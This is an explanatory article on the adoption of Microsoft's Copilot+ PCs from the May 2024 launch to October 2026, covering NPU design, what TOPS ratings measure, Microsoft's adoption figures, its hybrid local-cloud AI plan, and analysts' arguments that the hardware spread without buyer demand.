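# Copilot+ PC adoption from the 2024 launch to Microsoft's October 2026 figures

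## What a Copilot+ PC is and how the hardware standard works

Copilot+ PCs are Windows 11 computers that meet a hardware standard Microsoft set in 2024 for running AI models locally. In October 2026, Pavan Davuluri, Microsoft's executive vice president of Windows and devices, said they made up over 40 percent of the laptops that manufacturers were building for business, or tens of millions of PCs a year. Microsoft was also seeing more than two trillion AI inferences a month run locally, in search, imaging, video calls and other features, Millward reported in *Microsoft Touts ‘Hybrid Intelligence,’ Agent Security Push And New AI PCs* (2026).

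"Locally" means on the user's computer rather than on a cloud server. An inference is one run of a trained model on one input. That input may be a long question to a language model or a single frame of video, so the number of inferences depends heavily on the feature. A webcam effect that runs one model on every frame, at 30 frames a second, makes 108,000 inferences in an hour-long call, even if the user switched it on only once, months ago.

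### The May 2024 launch

Microsoft announced Copilot+ PCs on May 20, 2024, at its campus in Redmond, Washington. The first machines went on sale on June 18, starting at $999. At the announcement, Davuluri, who then led the Windows and devices engineering team, said every Copilot+ PC would have at least 16 gigabytes of memory, at least 256 gigabytes of solid-state storage, and a neural processing unit (NPU) capable of at least 40 trillion operations per second, or 40 TOPS (transcript in Nadella and Mehdi's *Introducing Copilot+ PCs*, 2024). An NPU is circuitry for running neural networks at low power. It is separate from the CPU, which runs ordinary programs, and the GPU, which draws graphics.

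The memory and storage requirements were ordinary for a $999 laptop, so the NPU requirement determined which PCs qualified. Yusuf Mehdi, the executive vice president who presented the category with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the first generation of NPUs in Windows PCs reached up to 10 TOPS. A laptop that its maker had sold as ready for AI a few months earlier therefore had at most a quarter of the required NPU performance.

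Microsoft reserved a set of Windows features for machines that met the standard. Cocreator, in the Paint program, redraws a user's rough sketch to match a text description. Live Captions turns speech in more than 40 languages into English subtitles, even offline. The set also included tools for restyling and generating pictures, new webcam effects, and Recall, a searchable record of what has appeared on the screen. The image generators run on the NPU but still rely on the cloud. Davuluri told the launch audience that Microsoft's Azure servers would moderate the content and sign the finished pictures, and according to the company's later notes, the tools require a Microsoft account and an internet connection.

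Microsoft gave no sales forecast for Copilot+ PCs at the event. Mehdi estimated that people would buy over 50 million "AI PCs" in the following 12 months while describing machines with the first generation of NPUs, and turned to Copilot+ PCs, "the next generation", only in the next sentence. The transcript does not support a launch report on the site TechYes that says Microsoft expected to sell 50 million laptops under the Copilot+ name. Mehdi's 50 million included 10 TOPS laptops, which would have failed the new standard, so the number can't be used to judge how Copilot+ PCs sold in their first year.

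### How an NPU works

Running a neural network consists almost entirely of multiplication and addition. Each layer takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness values in a patch of an image. To produce one output, it multiplies each number by a stored number, called a weight, and adds up the products. It repeats this with different weights for each further output. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs a million multiplications and about as many additions, and a network has many such layers.

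A circuit called a multiply-accumulate unit performs each of these steps. It computes a × b + c in one tick of the chip's clock, and an NPU packs hundreds or thousands of these units into a dense grid, according to Applied EE's *NPUs, DSPs & Accelerator Architectures*. The outputs in a layer don't depend on one another, so all the units can work at once. Adding units makes the NPU faster if data reaches them fast enough.

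Two design choices keep the power down. One is low precision. Engineers usually train networks with 16-bit or 32-bit floating-point numbers, but an NPU does most of its work on 8-bit integers, which can take only 256 different values. Engineers have to rescale and round the weights to fit that range, which loses some accuracy. But each weight then takes a quarter of the memory of a 32-bit number, and the multipliers are much smaller, so more of them fit on the chip and each operation uses less energy.

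The other choice is to give the NPU its own fast memory right beside the grid, because fetching a number from the computer's main memory takes far more energy than multiplying it. The NPU loads a block of weights into this memory and uses each weight on many inputs before it fetches the next block. In many designs, each unit also passes its partial sums directly to a neighbour instead of writing them back to memory.

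A CPU can do the same arithmetic, but it uses much of its energy fetching and decoding instructions and predicting which way a program will branch. This lets it run many kinds of programs, but that flexibility is wasted on a job that repeats one operation millions of times. A GPU is far better suited to parallel work and is often faster than an NPU, but it also has hardware for graphics and high-precision arithmetic, and laptop makers generally have to let it draw more power to reach that speed. An NPU does only a few kinds of calculation in a predictable order, so its designers can leave out most of the control circuitry.

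The power saving matters most for continuous work. Blurring the background of a video call is a small job for any processor, but it is repeated 30 times a second throughout the call, and on battery power an extra ten watts for an hour uses a noticeable part of the charge. Davuluri told the launch audience that the new NPUs use barely a few watts even at full load. Microsoft's *How the NPU is paving the way toward a more intelligent Windows* says that using the NPU also leaves the CPU and GPU free for other things. A demonstration at the launch gave some support for this. Presenter Erica Arnold used the video editor CapCut to cut five dancers out of a minute-long clip, and the NPU carried almost all of the load while running at 67 percent of its capacity.

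Microsoft's boldest efficiency claim was that Copilot+ PCs were up to 100 times as efficient as other PCs at AI work. On stage, Davuluri made the comparison with traditional PCs from a few years before. A footnote in the launch post, Microsoft's *Introducing Copilot+ PCs* (2024), gives a narrower basis for the claim. Testers had a small language model repeatedly read a prompt of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) on pre-release machines with Qualcomm chips and on a Windows PC with an Nvidia 4080, a powerful gaming graphics processor that uses a lot of energy. The test is fair evidence that an NPU can do this job with much less energy than a big GPU, but it didn't measure the saving over the processor in an ordinary office laptop.

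### What 40 TOPS measures

A TOPS rating comes from a multiplication and not from a speed test. Qualcomm (2024), whose Snapdragon chips powered the first Copilot+ PCs, gives the formula:

TOPS = 2 × number of multiply-accumulate units × clock frequency ÷ 1 trillion

The factor of 2 is there because each unit does a multiplication and an addition in every cycle. A hypothetical NPU with a grid of 128 rows and 128 columns has 16,384 units. At 1.25 gigahertz, or 1.25 billion cycles a second, it would perform 16,384 × 2 × 1.25 billion = 40.96 trillion operations a second. That is about 41 TOPS, just enough to qualify. A grid with a quarter as many units at the same clock speed would reach about 10 TOPS, the level of the first generation.

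At a clock speed of 1 gigahertz, the 16,384-unit grid drops to 33 TOPS and no longer meets the standard, even though its hardware is unchanged. Semiconductor Engineering's *Looking Beyond TOPS/W* gives a similar example, in which a larger design goes from 108 to 135 TOPS through clock speed alone. It adds that the industry has no standard way of configuring NPUs or reporting their results.

TOPS ratings don't always count the same kind of operation. Makers usually quote the rate for 8-bit integers, and the same chip will generally run slower on 16-bit numbers. Some also quote "sparse" TOPS. Networks contain many weights at or near zero, and a sparse figure can include the operations that hardware avoids by skipping them. Qualcomm (2025) objects that this method tends to reduce accuracy and make development harder, and says its own figures are usually "dense", meaning they count only operations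 the chip performs. Qualcomm has an obvious interest in the argument, but a buyer comparing two labels needs to know which kind of figure is on each. Intel's *Decoding AI Inferencing Hardware Performance* compares the situation to the years when shoppers ranked processors by gigahertz, which became unreliable once designs diverged.

The larger gap is between the peak and what a real program gets. TechnoLynx's *TOPS Performance Across the Hardware-Software Stack* points out that the formula assumes every unit is busy in every cycle and never waits for data. Real workloads do not behave like that. Suppose a language model has three billion weights of 8 bits each, about 3 gigabytes, and the laptop's memory can deliver 120 gigabytes a second. To write one token of an answer, the processor has to read nearly all the weights once, so it can write at most about 40 tokens a second. Each token takes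 about six billion operations, so at that pace the NPU is doing 0.24 trillion operations a second, about 0.6 percent of a 41 TOPS peak. An NPU with twice the rating would write no faster. Cutting the weights to 4 bits would roughly double the speed, because there would be half as much to read.

When the model reads a prompt, by contrast, all the tokens are available at once, so each weight, once fetched, can be used for all of them. With a 512-token prompt on the same imaginary laptop, delivering the weights from memory takes about 0.025 seconds, while the arithmetic takes at least 0.075 seconds. The multiply-accumulate units are therefore the limit, and a higher TOPS rating does help. Microsoft based its claim of 100-fold efficiency on this kind of work, which favors an NPU most.

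A program gets no benefit from an NPU, whatever the NPU's rating, unless developers have adapted the program to use it. An NPU from Qualcomm does not run code written for one from Intel or AMD. Developers have to convert a model to low precision, compile it with tools for the particular chip, and run any operation the NPU cannot perform elsewhere, usually on the CPU. Microsoft tried to take over some of this work with what it then called the Windows Copilot Runtime, a layer of Windows with more than 40 ready-made models that programs could use.

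The 40 TOPS entry requirement guarantees a certain amount of arithmetic hardware at a certain clock speed, but it doesn't show how fast a given feature will run or whether the owner will ever use one.

### Copilot+ PC, AI PC and Copilot

"AI PC" is the industry's looser term, usually for any computer with an NPU. Every Copilot+ PC is an AI PC, but the Intel AI PCs on sale in May 2024 could not quite reach 10 TOPS and were not Copilot+ PCs, according to StorageReview. When StorageReview asked people at Intel, AMD and Dell what this meant for the new features, the answers conflicted, and some thought the features would still run on the older machines, only more slowly. According to a later clarification, Recall and several other features would need an NPU of 40 TOPS or better. By June 2026, Microsoft was reportedly testing ways around this rule by using graphics cards in place of NPUs (Morales,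 2026, *Microsoft is reportedly testing Copilot+ AI features with discrete GPUs*).

Microsoft used the terms "AI PC" and "Copilot+ PC" from the start. *Accelerating innovation* (2024), its launch message to businesses, urged them to include Copilot+ PCs "alongside new Windows AI PCs" when they replaced machines before support for Windows 10 ended in October 2025. Microsoft's use of "AI PC" has since changed. Its shopping page, *Copilot+ PCs*, describes an AI PC as one that people can talk to, show things to and give tasks to through Copilot, and calls Copilot+ PCs "advanced AI PCs". By that definition, a computer hardly needs an NPU. Engadget's *Microsoft's Copilot+ AI PC plan fizzled, but it still served a purpose* reports that the "Hey Copilot" voice command and Copilot Vision, which analyzes what is on the screen, both run in the cloud and work without a 40 TOPS chip. Sales figures for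 AI PCs can therefore cover many more machines than Copilot+ PCs.

Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, is a separate product from Copilot+ PCs and works on Windows PCs of all kinds. Copilot+ PCs have a Copilot key on the keyboard, but so do many other new Windows 11 machines. At the launch Mehdi promised that Copilot would soon use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that ran on servers. Organisations that wanted the version for Microsoft's office programs had to buy it separately, whichever laptops they chose. In October 2026 Microsoft was still saying that Copilot would use local models "in the coming months", Millward reported. A person can use Copilot without using the NPU, and vice versa.

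### The order in which qualifying chips arrived

For the first weeks, all Copilot+ PCs used Qualcomm chips. In May 2024, Tom's Hardware's *Copilot+ PCs* described the range as laptops with Snapdragon X chips, with no plans for desktops. Acer, ASUS, Dell, HP, Lenovo, Samsung and Microsoft's own Surface brand had machines ready, including business models from Dell and Lenovo.

The Snapdragon chips use the Arm architecture, whereas nearly all Windows software had been written for the x86 architecture used by Intel and AMD. Programs without an Arm version had to run through Prism, a translation layer that Microsoft introduced with the new machines. Microsoft calculated that people spent 87 percent of their app time in apps with native Arm versions. That may be enough for a home user, but an organisation that depended on an old program without an Arm version had good reason to wait for Copilot+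 PCs with Intel or AMD chips.

| Chips | NPU rating | First laptops on sale | Exclusive features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm Snapdragon X Elite and X Plus | 45 TOPS | June 2024 | From June 2024, without Recall |
| AMD Ryzen AI 300 | 50 TOPS, up to 55 in one HP laptop | Summer 2024 | General rollout from March 2025 |
| Intel Core Ultra 200V ("Lunar Lake") | 48 TOPS | September 2024 | General rollout from March 2025 |

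The AMD and Intel ratings come from Micro Center's *What is TOPS?*, and both are higher than Qualcomm's. The features still reached Qualcomm's machines about nine months earlier. The delay was due to software, since the AMD and Intel hardware already met the standard.

The delay affected AMD's buyers most, because the laptops they bought in August 2024 met the hardware standard but had none of the Copilot+ features. Microsoft had introduced these HP, Acer and ASUS laptops in its mid-July post *Devices hit the market with new AMD Ryzen AI 300 Series chips* (2024). They exceeded 40 TOPS, but Microsoft promised only that they would be "eligible" for free updates with the features "when available", and gave no date. Digital Trends (2024) reported that AMD and Intel had both insisted the features would come to their chips, but neither would offer a firm timetable.

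At the start of September, around the IFA electronics fair in Berlin, Microsoft's *Copilot+ PCs expand availability with new AMD and Intel silicon* (2024) added both makers' chips to the category and said their machines would begin to receive the features in November. On stage at Intel's launch, Davuluri repeated the promise for every design with a Core Ultra 200V chip and the latest version of Windows, according to Engadget's *Copilot+ features are coming in November to AI PCs*. In October AMD launched the Ryzen AI PRO 300 series, a version of its chips for business computers, and Microsoft announced that these also power Copilot+ PCs.

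November turned out to be too early. Microsoft announced the rollout of Live Captions, Cocreator and the two image tools in Photos to all three makers' machines on March 31, 2025, in *Expanding Copilot+ PC experiences across AMD, Intel and Snapdragon powered devices* (2025), and planned to spread the release over the following month. Thurrott's *Microsoft Highlights New AI Experiences on AMD and Intel-powered Copilot+ PCs* (2025) described the company as "slowly but surely starting to bridge the feature gap". Some of the gap remained, as only Snapdragon owners got a new version of Voice Access, which lets people control a PC by speaking in ordinary phrases. AMD and Intel owners were to get it later in the year. Snapdragon owners were also ahead on captions in Chinese.

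Nvidia became a supplier of Copilot+ PC chips in October 2026. Its RTX Spark chip powers Copilot+ PCs from Microsoft, Dell, HP, Lenovo, ASUS and MSI, which are due to start shipping on October 16. Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra starts at $2,599 and has the same Copilot+ label as the $999 laptops of 2024. Microsoft says the Ultra can run AI models with more than 120 billion parameters without the cloud.

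## Microsoft's case that Copilot+ PCs have been widely adopted

Microsoft gave its adoption figures on October 7, 2026, at a Windows and Surface event at Dogpatch Studios in San Francisco, which it also streamed online. The event was mainly about AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. *Microsoft shows off new Windows software, revamped for agentic AI* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Nadella presented Windows as a system for running agents, partly on the PC and partly in the cloud, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joined him on stage.

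### The three figures

CRN, a trade publication for companies that resell and install computer systems, reported all three figures the next day. In Millward's report, Davuluri's 40 percent refers to "laptops being built for business", "comprising tens of millions of PCs a year", and the third figure is "more than 2 trillion inferences per month running locally". Millward attributes the two hardware figures to Davuluri and the inference figure to Microsoft, but paraphrases all three, so the wording may not be the company's own. Davuluri's blog post of the same day, which a Windows forum reposted as *Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence*, opens with a five-point summary of the plans for Windows. The summary mentions neither Copilot+ PCs nor adoption.

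The phrase "tens of millions" could describe the Copilot+ PCs or all the business laptops. The smallest number that anyone would call tens of millions is about 20 million. If that counts Copilot+ business laptops, manufacturers are building 20 million of them a year out of just under 50 million business laptops. If it counts all business laptops, only a little over 8 million of them are Copilot+ machines. Millward also wrote "PCs" here, not "laptops", so Davuluri may have meant every Copilot+ PC, including consumer models. In that case, nobody can work out one figure from the other. The obvious way to check is to compare Microsoft's figure with independent shipment estimates.

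The 40 percent figure has no stated period or region. "Being built" could refer to one recent month, a quarter or a full year, and if the share is rising quickly, it would differ considerably depending on the period. The figure could be worldwide or limited to certain markets. It leaves out desktops and consumer laptops, and it's unclear whether laptops for schools and governments count as business machines.

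The figure is also a share of production, which is higher than the share in use when a product is new. If a company replaces a quarter of its laptops each year and chooses Copilot+ PCs for 40 percent of the replacements, they will make up 10 percent of its laptops after the first year. Some laptops will also spend months in a warehouse before anyone buys them.

The main uncertainty about the inference figure is which computers it covers. Millward's sentence about it doesn't mention Copilot+ PCs. Other Windows machines can also run small models, on a CPU, a GPU or an older, slower NPU. Microsoft encourages this with Windows ML, software that helps developers run models inside their own programs. *Windows ML is generally available* (2025), Microsoft's announcement of the full release, refers to "harnessing every Windows device". The two trillion could therefore be the total for Copilot+ PCs,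 for all PCs with an NPU, or for all Windows 11 PCs. It may also include models in other companies' programs. Microsoft may have counted the inferences directly or estimated them from a sample of machines. The number of users or tasks can't be worked out from the total.

### Microsoft's earlier statements

In January 2025, seven months after the first machines went on sale, Nadella said on an earnings call that Copilot+ PCs had made up 15 percent of premium-priced laptops in the United States over the holiday season. He expected most PCs sold in the next several years to be Copilot+ PCs.

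The 15 percent and over 40 percent figures cover different markets, so the difference between them doesn't measure growth. The first is a share of premium laptops sold in the United States during one season, while the second is a share of business laptops at all prices, possibly worldwide. Copilot+ PCs started at $999 in 2024, so their share of premium laptops was almost certainly higher than their share of all laptops. If premium models were a third of American sales, for example, and no cheaper laptop qualified, then 15 percent of premium laptops was 5 percent of the market. On that assumption, growth since then has been steeper than the two percentages suggest, provided that consumer laptops have kept pace with business ones, which Davuluri's figure doesn't show.

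On its October 2025 earnings call, Microsoft said that every Windows 11 PC was now an AI PC, according to TipRanks' *Microsoft says customers adopting 365 Copilot at faster rate than prior suites*. Microsoft cited a spoken wake word for Copilot and Copilot's ability to see what is on the screen. Neither feature needs a 40 TOPS NPU. Because this label applies to Windows 11 PCs regardless of hardware, the claim doesn't show how many people have adopted Copilot+ PCs.

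The following month Microsoft held Ignite, its annual conference for business customers. Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) names the clothing company Levi Strauss as a customer for Copilot+ PCs from the Surface range. This is evidence that a large organisation found the machines suitable, but it does not show how many others did.

James Howell, Microsoft's vice president of Windows marketing, went further in an interview with Engadget around the end of 2025, calling it "the fastest adoption I've seen of a new category of hardware" and saying it had outpaced the normal generational shift in silicon. That pace is hard to beat, because buyers move to a new generation of laptop chips with little effort as the old one goes off sale. To exceed it, manufacturers or customers would have to favor Copilot+ PCs over other new machines. Howell said he couldn't give exact sales numbers, and instead cited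 year-on-year growth in the Windows business over the previous two or three months. That period probably included the end of support for Windows 10 in October 2025, which gave organizations a reason to replace old PCs whether or not they wanted an NPU.

Davuluri's figures improved on these statements. They cover Copilot+ PCs rather than AI PCs in general, specify a type of buyer, and give at least an order of magnitude.

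### Why Microsoft counts machines before software

Few programs used the NPU when Copilot+ PCs went on sale, but Microsoft argues that people should have bought the hardware anyway, because developers have more reason to support the NPU when more people own one. Adapting a program costs a developer about the same however many people own a PC with an NPU. Suppose adapting a photo editor to three makers' chips costs $300,000, and each suitable PC in use then brings in an average of 10 cents a year in extra sales. One million such PCs would bring in $100,000 a year, and the developer might never recover the money, while 30 million would bring in $3 million a year.

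Developers therefore have reason to wait until more people own the machines, and buyers have reason to wait until more software is available. Microsoft and the PC makers can end this standoff by putting the NPU into laptops that people would buy anyway. Each round of replacements then increases the number of possible users for a program without raising the cost of developing it.

Microsoft has used itself as an example when making this case to businesses. In *AI in action*, its internal IT department describes Windows 11 and Copilot+ PCs as "a foundation to build on for future developments in AI". This reasoning has some force for an organisation that keeps a laptop for four years, because it has to guess which programs its staff will be using at the end of that time. If it guesses wrong, it has paid for an AI processor that its staff don't use.

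The company has also tried to lower developers' costs with Windows ML. At Build, its developer conference, in June 2026, Nadella said developers could count on local AI running "across all of the install base", according to APH Networks' *At Build 2026, Microsoft Sent a Clear Message* (2026), a repost of a PCMag article. PCMag took this as a sign that Microsoft's plans no longer depended on Copilot+ PCs alone. But the commercial logic was still that developers will do the work if enough computers can run the result.

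If this argument is right, low use of the NPU in the first few years doesn't prove that Copilot+ PCs have failed, because Microsoft always expected the software to come later. Success also requires developers to respond by writing programs that people use, so a large number of machines doesn't prove that Copilot+ PCs have succeeded. The number that should matter to developers is how many capable PCs are in use, including those from earlier years. Davuluri instead emphasized the share of current production, which mainly shows how fast that number is growing.

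Software for Copilot+ PCs had been slow to arrive. Bowden (2026) wrote in *Windows 11's Hybrid Intelligence features will breathe new life into Copilot+ PCs* that the new features followed "a period of stagnation". By the time of the event, the first Copilot+ PCs were more than two years old, a good part of a business laptop's working life.

### Cost and privacy

Davuluri told the audience in San Francisco that Windows "unlocks unmetered intelligence", meaning that there is no per-token charge when a model runs on a PC. Cloud providers usually charge developers and businesses for each token a model reads or writes. An agent that works for hours uses far more tokens than a person who asks a few questions a day, because it reads files, writes plans, checks results and often rereads its earlier work at each new step.

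Signal65's *Unmetered Intelligence*, an analyst report that draws on Microsoft's announcements at Build 2026, finds that businesses' spending on model APIs (paid connections to AI models in the cloud) more than doubled to about $8.4 billion by mid-2025. Because the price of a token fell, usage must have grown faster than spending. The report contrasts this with Aion 1.0 Instruct and Aion 1.0 Plan, local models on Windows that can do an agent's reasoning with no charge per token.

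"Unmetered" use still costs money. The owner pays for the NPU and memory as part of the laptop, and for the electricity. A model that fits on a laptop is also usually less capable than the best cloud models, and someone has to redo any task it gets wrong. Who saves money depends on the product. A business that pays by the token saves directly when work moves to its own PCs. When Microsoft offers a feature at a flat price or for free, Microsoft saves first because it no longer has to run that work on its servers.

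Microsoft's *AI capabilities in modern Windows ecosystems* lists privacy among the benefits of running AI locally, since sensitive data can be processed without being sent to the cloud, along with faster responses and better energy efficiency. Microsoft's *The shift towards local hybrid AI* adds that local models make a program less dependent on a constant network connection. A law firm, for example, could use a local model to search confidential files without having to trust an outside company's servers. However, this protection applies only while the work stays on the PC, and under the plan Microsoft announced in October, some of the work will be done elsewhere.

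### The "hybrid intelligence" plan

Microsoft calls its plan "hybrid intelligence". Davuluri's post describes Windows as a platform on which agents run locally "when it makes sense" and "reach the cloud when they need to". The general idea dates back to at least September 2025, when the Windows ML announcement opened with "The future of AI is hybrid". Microsoft's *Build 2026* (2026) again described work that could run on the device, in the cloud or across both. At the October event, Microsoft added more of the software that would decide where each task runs.

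This step is called routing. When a user gives an agent a job, the router determines whether a local model can handle it or it needs a larger model on a server. Jacob Andreou, the head of Copilot, gave the example of a user preparing a tax return. Copilot could collect the necessary files from across the laptop without using the cloud, which Herrera reported would make the job cheaper and faster. Finding and sorting files doesn't take a very powerful model. If the user then asked a difficult question about tax law, the router might reasonably send that part to the cloud, and would have to include enough about the user's circumstances to get a useful answer.

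Windows routes tasks between the PC and the cloud using HydraFusion, a system from Microsoft's GitHub division. According to Millward's *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (2026), Microsoft planned to release it on Windows as an experimental preview in October. With the user's permission, Copilot would also be able to read files on the PC and take actions there. The Rundown AI's *Microsoft's hybrid AI vision*, a feature made in partnership with Microsoft, describes the company as positioning itself to control both local and cloud computing. Microsoft sells the operating system and rents out the servers, so it can earn money wherever a task runs.

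An agent that can open files and act on a computer can also do damage there. Microsoft therefore made Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) generally available on the day of the event. An organisation can use MXC to set which files and networks an agent may access, and Windows enforces those limits while the agent runs. According to Davuluri's post, the system also gives agents their own identities, so that an IT department can tell an agent's actions from the user's.

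The adoption figures supported the plan in two ways. The production figures suggested that organisations already had, or would soon have, many PCs that could do the local half of the work, which was especially relevant to the businesses Microsoft was trying to persuade. The inference figure suggested that local AI was already routine on Windows rather than experimental. Both points were useful to Microsoft, which had met resistance. *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) reported that Davuluri had faced a customer backlash after he described Windows as an "agentic OS" in November 2025. Many users had also complained about how often Copilot appeared in Windows.

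The evidence is weaker for agents than for existing features. Microsoft linked the two trillion inferences to search, imaging and video calls, where small models do short, repetitive jobs. An agent that writes code or plans a long task needs a much larger language model. For the new Nvidia-powered machines, Microsoft is shrinking its own coding model, MAI Code 1.1 Flash, by about 80 percent by storing each weight in 3 bits. Microsoft also offers a version of Nvidia's Nemotron that stores more than 70 billion parameters in 2 bits each and needs just over 20 gigabytes of memory.

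A Copilot+ PC with the minimum 16 gigabytes of memory couldn't hold that version of Nemotron even if it ran nothing else. It could use smaller local models and send harder tasks to the cloud, as hybrid intelligence allows. But a laptop can count toward Davuluri's 40 percent and still be unable to run some of the models Microsoft presented alongside the figure. Many Windows users have even less memory. On November 3, 2026, Microsoft published a post about improvements for Windows 11 PCs with 8 gigabytes, half of what the Copilot+ standard requires.

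## The case that the hardware spread without buyers choosing it

Most of Microsoft's critics accept that laptops with powerful NPUs have become common, but they dispute that buyers' interest in AI had much to do with it. *AI PCs*, an analysis by Context, a firm that tracks sales through technology distributors, gives an early version of this view. At the beginning of 2025, AI PCs made up nearly 40 percent of the notebooks sold by the largest European distributors, up from 10 percent a year earlier. Context attributed the growth to manufacturers building NPUs into more new models, and saw no surge in people looking for AI features.

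Kieren Jessop, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Engadget in late 2025 that in a typical purchase, a customer goes to buy a device "and that device just so happens to have an NPU". Jitesh Ubrani of IDC, another research firm, said AI "has yet to be a purchase driver among PC buyers", according to Tom's Hardware's *People don't buy AI PCs because of AI*. By September 2026, TechSpot's *Nobody wanted an "AI PC," so Microsoft stopped calling it that* (2026) treated it as settled that customers had needed new PCs and the new PCs happened to include NPUs.

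### The argument step by step

Modern laptop chips package the NPU with the CPU, so a manufacturer that wants the latest CPU also gets an NPU. If chipmakers put an NPU of 40 TOPS or more into their mainstream chips, most new laptops with enough memory and storage will meet the Copilot+ standard. Organisations replace their laptops every few years and choose from the models on sale at the time, and more of those models will qualify as older chips go off sale. The Copilot+ share of new laptops will then rise even if no buyer wants the AI features, so a rising share is not evidence that buyers want them.

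The final sentence follows logically if the chips changed, the laptops were due for replacement, and buyers took what was available. Each of these factual claims needs evidence.

A simple model shows why the share reveals so little. Let *s* be the fraction of laptops on offer that qualify, and *d* the fraction of buyers who insist on one that does. Everyone else buys in proportion to what is on offer. Then:

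Copilot+ share = d + (1 − d) × s

If nobody insists, the share equals *s*, so it rises from 10 to 40 percent when *s* does. But the share is also 40 percent if only a quarter of the laptops on offer qualify and a fifth of buyers insist, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. Nobody can tell from the share alone which of these markets produced it. Davuluri's figure of over 40 percent is even weaker evidence of demand because it is a share of production.

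The argument is consistent with some buyers wanting a Copilot+ PC, as one in five did in the second market. Concluding that nobody wanted one would require separate evidence about buyers' motives.

### The evidence on chips and replacement

The claim about mainstream chips was false at first. Dean McCarron of Mercury Research estimated in Tom's Hardware's *Copilot PCs represent only a tiny fraction of laptop sales* that about 36 percent of laptop processors sold in the third quarter of 2024 had an NPU. Most of those were Intel Meteor Lake and AMD Ryzen Pro chips, which fell short of the Copilot+ standard. In July 2025, the analyst firm Futurum Group (2025) still found that the "vast majority" of AI PC shipments had less than Copilot+ performance.

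The 2026 chips made the claim much more plausible. Laptops with Intel's Core Ultra Series 3, which has an NPU of up to 50 TOPS, were due in stores from late January. AMD's competing chips reached 60 TOPS and Qualcomm's 80, according to the retailer Galaxus. By July, Series 3 had more than 400 consumer and business designs, and AI PCs accounted for two thirds of Intel's PC chip revenue, according to Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026). It is unclear how many of those PCs met Microsoft's standard, because "AI PC" is a broader term. Intel quoted the 50 TOPS rating for its top models, but the Series 3 family also includes chips for cheaper laptops.

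Analysts had predicted rapid growth in AI PCs without relying on enthusiasm for AI. Omdia forecast that they would make up 55 percent of shipments in 2026, and Jessop attributed the steep rise mainly to the industry's product roadmaps. IDC (2025) forecast 57 percent and said the industry shared Microsoft's hope that software would follow the hardware. TechRadar reported that Makoto Ohno, Intel's president in Japan, wanted AI-capable PCs to become standard.

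The evidence on replacement is stronger. The research firm Gartner (2026) estimated that PC shipments grew 9.1 percent in 2025, to more than 270 million. It attributed the growth to Windows 11 upgrades and to companies stocking up before memory prices rose, neither of which involves an NPU. Communications of the ACM quoted a 2024 prediction by the advisory firm Forrester that cost, security, privacy and the end of Windows 10 would be the main drivers of AI PC adoption, because a better user experience "almost never" changes what IT departments buy.

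The Copilot+ share can also rise because shipments of other laptops fall. Global PC shipments fell by an estimated 21 to 22.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *CNBC Reports 20% Intel Share Drop After Results; Company Flags PC Slowdown* (2026). If manufacturers had been building 50 million business laptops a year, including 15.6 million Copilot+ PCs, the Copilot+ share would have been 31 percent. If they then cut only other models and the total fell by 22 percent to 39 million, the share would rise to 40 percent. The downturn could also have lowered the share. A memory shortage was holding back PC sales, and a Copilot+ PC needs at least 16 gigabytes, so expensive memory may have hurt sales of these machines more than sales of cheaper ones.

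### What buyers did when they had a choice

The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that buyers take whatever is on offer, because in 2025 many didn't. Intel executive Michelle Johnston Holthaus reported "much greater demand" for chips one or two generations old, according to TechSpot. Intel's direct customers are mostly PC makers, and Holthaus said they wanted the older chips to hit the prices consumers were demanding. One of those chips, Raptor Lake, has no NPU. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's AI PC chips aren't selling well* reported that Intel ran short of capacity on the production line for its older chips.

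Context's figures fit this. While AI PCs were heading for 40 percent of notebook sales, Copilot+ PCs made up only about 5 percent of AI PC sales, or roughly 2 percent of all notebooks. NPUs spread quickly in ordinary laptops at ordinary prices, but slowly when buyers had to pay extra for a powerful NPU. That suggests weak demand for the NPU itself, but the first Copilot+ PCs also used Arm chips, and Context also blamed worries about software compatibility. Some buyers may have wanted the AI features but decided that Arm was too risky.

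If buyers could turn down Copilot+ PCs in early 2025, something must have changed before these machines reached 40 percent of business production. Sceptics can point to cheaper qualifying chips and the retirement of older ones. Alternatively, buyers may have begun to value the hardware. David Naranjo of the market research firm Counterpoint Research predicted this for 2026, arguing that as 40 TOPS chips reached mainstream prices, AI would become "a rationale to refresh, not just a nice-to-have". Gartner's *Market Share Alert* (April 2026) explained businesses' purchases in both ways, citing a delayed move to Windows 11 and "the upgrade to AI PCs".

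Ubrani said many businesses struggled to see an immediate use for AI PCs but bought them anyway to be ready for future software. This motive doesn't clearly support either side, because a company that pays extra for this reason has chosen the NPU even if it doesn't care about any feature that uses it today. The site xpu.pub was unconvinced when Intel gave the same explanation in 2025, because the NPUs in several of Intel's AI PC chips were too weak to protect much against obsolescence, though this objection is weaker for Copilot+ PCs.

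### Whether the features needed an NPU

Engadget attributed the weak demand to Microsoft's failure to give people much reason to care about the NPU. In October 2025 Microsoft announced a set of Copilot features in *Making every Windows 11 PC an AI PC* (2025). By Engadget's count, only one of the new AI capabilities required an NPU. It was a small addition to Click to Do, a tool that offers actions for on-screen text and images, and it let users send a Zoom invitation by right-clicking an email address. Engadget concluded that the Copilot+ plan had "fizzled". It argued that most consumers wouldn't pay more without an outstanding AI program, and that the AI services people did want, such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's own Copilot, ran mostly in the cloud.

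In January 2026, Jessop made a similar point about businesses, telling the trade publication Channel Dive that they weren't buying AI PCs "exclusively for the NPU", since many of the advertised features worked without one. But Jessop also saw some interest. Omdia's research found that more than half of the organisations running AI on their own premises planned to add AI-capable devices within a year. Those organisations had already invested in AI, so their plans are weak evidence about ordinary buyers.

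About a year after the launch, Thurrott's *Microsoft, It's Time to Set Copilot+ PC Free* objected to the NPU requirement. Gaming PCs and workstations often have graphics processors with at least ten times the TOPS of the fastest NPU, but their owners got none of the Copilot+ features. The article called this limit artificial and said it excluded Microsoft's best Windows customers. Windows Central's *My biggest issue with Copilot+ isn't Windows Recall* had made the same complaint in 2024.

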